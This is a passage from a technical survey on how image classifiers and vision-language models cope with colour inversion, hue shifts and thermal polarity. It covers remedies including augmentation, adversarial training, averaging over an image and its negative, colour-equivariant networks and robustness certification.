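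In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence model for pneumonia from chest radiography*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2021) put a small separate network, the "Invert Checker", in front of their pneumonia detector. It takes a 64 × 64 version of the X-ray and predicts whether black and white are reversed. They trained it on 1,000 X-rays, half of them inverted.

The checker can be used when the DICOM setting is missing. Part of Kwon and colleagues' data came from a public American collection in PNG, an ordinary image format that doesn't carry the setting, so inversion has to be detected from the picture itself. This should be easy for a network. In the experiment with shifted labels, a network could tell the two versions apart for about 95% of small photographs, and chest X-rays are far more alike than photographs are.

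Kwon and colleagues do not report how well the pneumonia detector does on inverted X-rays. They trained six of their ten models with inverted copies, but those models also differed from the others in their data and training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of inversion.

The closest measurement for vision-language models comes from VISFLIP, which includes X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Jung and colleagues changed the contrast and mid-tones by factors between 0.80 and 1.25, roughly as a doctor might when adjusting the display. They first removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, which avoids the difficulty with MMMU-Pro. When they tried up to 50 versions of each image, the answer changed for 58.3% of the images with Qwen3-VL-8B and 51.0% with Gemma-3-12B. These adjustments never reverse polarity. A full inversion changes the picture far more and could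 plausibly change more answers, but Saxena and colleagues found that the visible size of a change was a poor guide to the harm it did.

Tests of medical models can easily miss this problem. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 12 general changes, including noise, blur, brightness, contrast and rotation, and adds scatter, exposure variation and grid patterns for X-rays, but it does not include inversion. The benchmark also adjusts the strength of each change until the image reaches a chosen level of similarity to the original, and inversion has no strength to adjust.

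### Thermal images

A thermal camera measures heat and assigns each temperature a shade. Warm things are light in the "white-hot" setting and dark in the "black-hot" setting, so with the same range of shades, one picture is the negative of the other. Operators switch polarity, which makes thermal images a natural place to test its effect, but the published measurements compare things other than polarity.

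The choice of colours in a thermal image can affect a vision-language model's accuracy. *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description* (2025) tested whether a model could tell from a thermal image if there was an object on a 3D printer's bed. When the bed was hot, the model was 83% accurate with grey-scale images and 92% accurate with "magma", a palette that runs from black through purple and orange to pale yellow. In both cases, every error was an object the model failed to report, 17 with grey-scale and 8 with magma. At room temperature, accuracy was 99% with grey-scale and 100% with magma.

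Magma, like white-hot grey-scale, gets steadily lighter from cold to hot. If the study used white-hot images, the two palettes have the same polarity, and the nine-point difference comes from magma's added hue and from how it spreads out similar temperatures. Some of the difference may also be chance, since there were only 17 errors against 8.

*HorusEye* (2026) tested how well models locate objects in pictures of emergency scenes. On thermal images, a Gemini model's accuracy fell by 37.7% and Qwen2-VL's by 63.6%, while fog and smoke lowered scores by only 10% to 15%. Inverting a photograph reverses every edge, but thermal imaging changes a picture less regularly. The original hues are lost, and brightness depends on temperature, so a warm face becomes lighter than a cold white wall while other edges keep their original direction. The thermal results therefore give little indication of how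 much accuracy these models would lose on a black-hot image compared with a white-hot one.

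## Training, architecture and certification as remedies

The most direct remedy for a classifier that fails on altered images is to train it on such images. This works well for the alteration used in training, but there is little evidence that it helps with others.

### Training on altered images

Hosseini and Poovendran introduced their attack on hue and saturation in 2018 and also trained a VGG16 network to resist it. Each epoch included the regular images and copies with hue and saturation shifted by random amounts from the full range of each. Its accuracy under the attack was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% for the undefended network. On regular images, its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 93.6% for the undefended network. That network was pretrained, so other differences in training may account for part of the 3.7-point gap.

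The attack still fooled the defended network on about 23% of the images it had classified correctly. Training used random shifts, whereas the attacker searches for a shift that fools the network. Hosseini and Poovendran warned that the network was probably still vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tried a similar remedy for colour inversion on handwritten digits and traffic signs. They fine-tuned networks trained on regular images, continuing the training on negatives alone. With more negatives, the networks did better on negatives and worse on regular images. Networks trained from scratch on negatives alone also did poorly on regular images. So a network does badly on whichever polarity its training lacked, and negatives are not harder in themselves.

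When few negatives were used in training, the fine-tuned networks outperformed the ones trained from scratch, but the advantage shrank as the number of negatives grew. Training on regular images therefore gives a network some features that are also useful for negatives. Later experiments with correctly labelled negatives showed that training on both versions avoids nearly all of the loss of accuracy on regular images.

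### When an automatic search chooses inversion

Most developers who augment their data want better accuracy on regular images, and inversion only sometimes provides it. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) had a program choose the augmentations. It could pick from 16 operations, including inversion and solarisation, and set how often and how strongly to apply each. It trained a small network with its choices, measured the network's accuracy on held-out regular images, and used the score to improve its next choices. It tried about 15,000 sets of choices per dataset.

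Each final policy has 25 pairs of operations, and every training image gets one pair at random. The published probabilities give the chance that an image is inverted.

| Dataset | Pairs that include inversion | Chance of inverting a training image |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 12 of 25 | 30.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 3 of 25 | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 of 25 | 0.8% |

Cubuk and colleagues say their search chose inversion for house numbers because a number's colour relative to the background matters more than the colour itself. A more specific reason is probably that some houses have dark numbers on light walls and others have the reverse, so the negative of one house number looks like another house number. The negative of a frog photo doesn't look like anything in CIFAR-10. *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks*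 (2019) describes a different search method that also repeatedly chose inversion for house numbers, so the choice is unlikely to be an accident of one search.

The policy for house numbers cut a Wide-ResNet's error rate from 1.5% to 1.1% with the full training set, and from 13.2% to 8.2% with only 1,000 training images. These gains come from the whole policy, and Cubuk and colleagues don't report how much inversion contributed.

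The search almost never chose inversion on CIFAR-10, which is evidence that inversion doesn't help with regular photographs. It never measured accuracy on negatives, so the result doesn't show whether inversion would help with those.

The ImageNet policy inverts about one training image in 14. Cubuk and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with it for 270 epochs, so each photograph appeared as a negative about 19 times on average. Such a network has therefore seen negatives in training before it is tested on them.

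### Searching for the worst combination during training

Random shifts leave gaps that an attacker's search can find. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, put the search into training. They combined six kinds of change:

- a hue shift of any angle
- saturation multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3
- contrast multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3
- a brightness shift of up to 0.2
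- a rotation of up to 10°
- a pixel perturbation of up to 8/255.

The method applies the semantic changes to an image one after another and uses the gradient to find a damaging amount of each. The order affects the result, so one version also searches for the worst order. Because training from scratch was unstable, the starting point was a network already hardened against pixel perturbations.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. "Semantic" means the first five changes together, and "all six" adds the pixel perturbation.

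| Training | Regular images | Semantic attack | All six | Pixel perturbation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hardened against pixel perturbations | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
| Hardened against all six | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 41.9% |

Hardening a network against pixel perturbations alone halved its accuracy under the semantic attack. Compared with that network, training on all six changes tripled accuracy under the semantic attack but lowered it by about 5 points on regular images and 7 points under pixel perturbations. On ImageNet, accuracy under the semantic attack rose from 20.6% for an ordinary network to 38.9%, but accuracy on regular photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.0%. The ImageNet training took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

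Training on image alterations found by search worked better than training on random ones. Hsiung and colleagues started with a network hardened with TRADES, which scored 8.1% under the semantic attack. Further training raised its score to 47.5% with random alterations and to 67.8% with the search.

These accuracies are probably too high, because the attack may be weak. When it searched over hue alone, it fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 14.4% of the images the network had classified correctly. A single random hue shift had fooled VGG16 about as often in 2018. The ResNet-50 may be more robust to hue, but a gradient search can also get stuck before it reaches a harmful angle. A stronger search would lower all three accuracies by amounts that are hard to predict.

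Hsiung and colleagues tested the five semantic changes over the same ranges they had trained on, so we can't tell from their results whether the protection extends to a new kind of change. Colour inversion is well outside those ranges. It replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, which is the same as applying a contrast factor of −1 and then adding 1 to the brightness. The contrast factors used in training were between 0.7 and 1.3, so they never swapped the darker and lighter sides of an edge. Some hue shifts do reverse edges, but there is little reason to expect this training to make a network much better at classifying inverted images.

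Some image changes have no simple formula to search over. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a separate network to turn dark photographs of traffic signs into bright ones, then using its output to train the classifier. Classifiers trained this way did 10% to 20% better than the baselines on real photographs of bright signs. The same approach might suit thermal images, which have no fixed relation to ordinary photographs.

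### Averaging over an image and its negative

A classifier can be made exactly invariant to inversion without any training. Let f(x) be the list of class scores that a classifier gives to an image x, and define

g(x) = ½[f(x) + f(1 − x)]

Putting the negative into g swaps the two terms:

g(1 − x) = ½[f(1 − x) + f(x)] = g(x)

So g gives an image and its negative exactly the same scores, whatever f is. The price is running f twice.

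Averaging a classifier's scores on an image and its negative guarantees that both get the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. The clearest case is a linear classifier. By the reflection formula, its scores on a negative are f(1 − x) = c − f(x), where c is twice its scores on a mid-grey image. The averaged scores are therefore g(x) = c/2 for every x. The averaged classifier is invariant to colour inversion, but it is useless because it gives the same answer to every picture.

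This cancellation doesn't happen in deeper networks. If the correct class has the highest score on both versions of an image, it also has the highest average score, so the averaged classifier g is correct whenever f classifies both versions correctly. The nine-layer network from 2017 does this for between 32% and 48% of CIFAR-10 photographs. For the rest, the outcome depends on the size of the score differences between classes.

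It also matters whether g averages scores or probabilities. Suppose a linear classifier with ten classes gives every class a score of 0 on mid-grey, and on some image gives the correct class 5 and the others 0. On the negative, the correct class then scores −5 and the others 0. The average scores are all 0, a ten-way tie. After softmax, the correct class has a probability of 0.94 on the original and almost 0 on the negative, while each wrong class has 0.01 on the original and 0.11 on the negative. The averages are 0.47 for the correct class and 0.06 for each of the others, so averaging probabilities gives the right answer.

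Averaging the probabilities works here because the classifier is confident on the regular image and unsure on the negative. If one wrong class had scored −5 on the regular image, it would score 5 on the negative, and averaging would leave it tied with the correct class. Averaging therefore helps only if the network's wrong answers on negatives are less confident than its right answers on regular images.

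Another option is to detect negatives and invert them back before classification, as the Invert Checker does for chest X-rays. If the detector were right for 95% of photographs, as the shifted-label experiment suggests, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the nine-layer network would score about 0.95 × 84.0 + 0.05 × 47.9 = 82.2% on both regular images and negatives. By this rough estimate, the correction would recover most of the accuracy lost on negatives and lower accuracy on regular images by less than two points.

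### Networks that keep track of hue

Invariance discards the information about which version of the image arrived. Equivariance keeps it. A layer Φ is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming the input transforms the output in a predictable way:

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the responses unchanged. Ordinary convolution is equivariant to position, so moving a cat to the left in an image moves the responses to the cat left by the same amount.

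*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) introduces layers that are equivariant to hue shifts. Each first-layer filter has three copies, with its colours rotated by 0°, 120° and 240°. A 120° turn moves the red weights to green, green to blue and blue to red. If a filter responds to a red petal, one of its copies responds equally strongly to a green petal of the same shape. The network therefore learns the shape once for all three hues, and an extra index in the output records which copy responded. Taking the largest response across the copies at a later layer makes the rest of the network invariant to these hue rotations.

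They compared ordinary ResNets with versions that had about the same number of weights but used the new layers in the first two of four stages. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy on the original test images and the second is average accuracy over hue shifts around the whole colour wheel. "Colour jitter" is augmentation with random colour changes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Flowers (102 species) | ImageNet |
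|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% / 85.3% | 66.8% / 13.4% | 69.7% / 54.7% |
| Equivariant | 93.9% / 91.4% | 68.4% / 33.3% | 70.0% / 62.3% |
| Ordinary, colour jitter | 93.0% / 92.9% | 68.8% / 68.4% | 69.4% / 67.1% |
| Equivariant, colour jitter | 93.9% / 93.8% | 71.7% / 71.4% | 69.4% / 68.7% |

The equivariant layers raised accuracy under hue shifts without lowering it on the original images. Colour jitter helped more and needs no new architecture. On flowers, it raised accuracy under hue shifts from 13.4% to 68.4%, while the new layers alone reached 33.3%. Combining the two gave the best or joint-best accuracy under hue shifts on all three datasets. These are average accuracies, so they don't measure performance against an attacker who picks the worst hue for each image.

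Three copies leave gaps between the hues they cover. On flowers, the equivariant network's accuracy peaked at hue shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°. Colour inversion shifts hue by 180°, which is 60° from the nearest peak, the largest distance possible.

More rotated copies of the filters would fill the gaps, but most rotations create impossible colours. A half-turn around the grey axis of the RGB cube replaces each channel value c with 2m − c, where m is the mean of the pixel's three channels. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), becomes (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), and no pixel can have a negative amount of red. Setting the red to zero gives (0, 0.67, 0.67), and another half-turn then gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a duller red instead of the original. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) avoids this by rotating the hue of the input image instead of the filters, in a colour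 space where every rotation is reversible. This reduced the equivariance error by more than a factor of 1,000. The paper also presents versions that are equivariant to shifts in saturation and luminance.

None of these networks is equivariant to inversion. A luminance shift lightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, so it preserves the polarity of edges except where pixel values clip, whereas inversion reverses it. The same method would work for inversion with only two copies, because inverting twice restores the original. The averaged classifier g is the crudest version of this method, since it processes the two copies separately and combines them only at the end.

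Lengyel and colleagues tried running one network on several hue-shifted copies of the whole image and merging the results in the final layer, but their first experiments were not promising. This suggests that merging only at the end is a poor choice. They note that sharing filters from the start has an advantage when a picture contains several objects, because each object can then have its own hue shift. The same reasoning would apply to colour inversion when a picture has a light object on a dark background beside a dark object on a light one.

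### When colour or polarity decides the answer

The main objection to colour invariance is that it discards useful information. Colour sometimes determines the correct label, as with a ripe tomato or a red signal light. It can also separate closely related species. Lengyel and colleagues give the example of monkshood, whose purple-blue colour distinguishes it from snapdragon.

An experiment with handwritten digits measured how much accuracy colour invariance can lose in an extreme case. The digits were coloured red, green or blue, and networks had to name both the digit and its colour, which makes 30 classes, some with far more training images than others. An ordinary network scored 71.6% and a colour-equivariant one 91.4%. A network trained on grey-scale copies scored 24.2%, and an equivariant network made invariant at its last layer scored 29.4%. These last two scores are close to the best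 that invariance allows, because a classifier that always gets the digit right but has to guess among three equally common colours scores 33.3%.

In a second experiment, each digit had a typical hue, and the researchers varied how much the hue of individual images deviated from it. The equivariant network performed better while hue was a reliable clue to the digit. Once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48°, the invariant network did better because hue was mostly noise.

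For real photographs, the effect of ignoring colour on accuracy depends on the dataset and the method. Colour jitter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.3% to 69.2%, but raised it from 76.5% to 80.6% on a collection of car models, where paint colour is irrelevant. It raised accuracy on flowers by 2 points, although colour helps identify them. One reason may be that jitter keeps a network from relying too heavily on the few colours in a small training set. Lengyel and colleagues also tested CIConv, an earlier layer designed to ignore changes in lighting. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.3% to 38.8%, but raised it by 3 points on the cars.

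In principle, invariance to colour inversion should reduce accuracy less than invariance to hue does on the coloured digits. A classifier that is invariant to inverting the whole image must give x and its negative, 1 − x, the same label, which causes an error only if both can occur as regular images with different labels. Hue invariance causes many such errors on the coloured digits, because rotating the hue of a red 3 by 120° gives a green 3, which belongs to another class. The negative of a frog photograph, however, is not a regular photograph of anything. Similarly, the negative of a healthy chest X-ray has dark bones, so it does not match a regular X-ray of pneumonia. Inversion does turn one class into another in tasks such as naming the colour of a patch or deciding whether a car is black or white.

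The accuracy losses that researchers have measured must therefore come mostly from how they made their networks invariant to colour inversion. Le and Kayal's units ignore the polarity of each edge separately, which also discards the relation between the polarities of neighbouring edges, and their network lost 5.3 points on regular CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained on both original and inverted images can still compare polarities within an image, and the one that Hosseini's group trained this way lost 1.4 points. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

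If changing an image's colour changes the correct answer, the sensible remedy is to change the training label too, as TigAug does for traffic lights.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

Training and testing can't rule out a harmful change that nobody tried. Certification tries to prove that none exists within a stated range. An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

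Colour inversion is trivial to certify against, because each image has only one inverted version and the classifier can be run on it. Hue, brightness and contrast can take any value in a range, so testing a grid of values leaves gaps. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tries a million rotation angles between 0° and 90°. Even if none of them fools the classifier, an angle between two of them might.

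Verification programs already existed for pixel perturbations. They compute a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, and certify an image if the correct class's score stays highest across the whole range. The simplest way to use them for a brightness change is to let every pixel vary independently by up to the same maximum amount, but this gives very loose bounds.

The edge filter [−1, +1] gives 0.7 on the patch [0.2, 0.9]. If each pixel can vary independently by up to 0.1 in either direction, the result can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. But a change in brightness adds the same number b to both pixels, so the result is still (0.9 + b) − (0.2 + b) = 0.7.

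Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, keeps this link between the pixels. It puts a small extra network in front of the classifier, whose only input is the size of the change. The original image becomes a set of constants in that network. The verifier then has to handle one or two varying numbers instead of thousands. This requires writing each change in terms of ReLUs, which is easy for brightness. Subtracting ReLU(t − 1) from ReLU(t) limits t to the range from 0 to 1, just as an image file does. Hue works too, because each colour channel rises and falls in straight lines around the colour wheel. With hue h measured from 0 to 6, the red part of a pure colour is

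1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

This equals 1 at red, falls to 0 between yellow and green, stays there until blue, and climbs back to 1 at magenta.

On digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, Semantify-NN certified ranges of semantic change about 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the same verifiers did when they treated each pixel as changing independently. Splitting the range into pieces and certifying each one widened it by another 100% to 300%. These figures don't measure the share of images that stay correctly classified. The baseline was also very weak, and Mohapatra and colleagues used small networks.

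Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certified much larger networks by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier applies many random versions of a change to the image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the change is a brightness shift drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the base classifier gives the same answer with probability p. If an attacker first shifts the image by b, the random shifts have the same distribution as before, but centred on b. For small b the two distributions overlap so much that the majority can't switch. The answer is safe as long as

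|b| < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, this gives 0.2 × 1.28 ≈ 0.26. The formula assumes that no pixel is cut off at 0 or 1. A program has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

The argument relies on two successive brightness shifts being equivalent to a single larger one. Li and colleagues call such changes "resolvable", a group that also includes contrast changes and Gaussian blur. Rotation isn't resolvable, because rotating an image requires estimating new pixel values between the old ones. This introduces a small error, which Li and colleagues bound separately.

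Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°, which means at least that share of test images keeps the correct label at every angle in the range. No earlier method had certified a useful share of ImageNet images against semantic changes. The certified accuracy is low compared with ordinary accuracy, but undefended networks can do very badly too. They found that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

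More recent work certifies changes that are harder to define. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes of colour, style, texture or background, and certifies the part of each change over which the model's prediction stays the same. In one example, making a samosa rounder eventually changes the prediction to "gyoza". The guarantee depends on how closely the described change matches the real one. The method allows for a set amount of mismatch, but there is no standard way to measure the real mismatch, so the paper also includes checks of examples by eye.

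*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies smoothing to concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts and then choose a label from them. The method flips concepts at random and certifies how far they can change without changing the label. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to redraw a radar image from several angles and take a majority vote on the label. This improved measured accuracy under attack but gives no certificate.

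A certificate, such as the one for the averaged classifier g, proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, or that the answer should stay the same when the image changes. For example, a traffic-light detector certified to give the same answer for every hue can't distinguish red from green.
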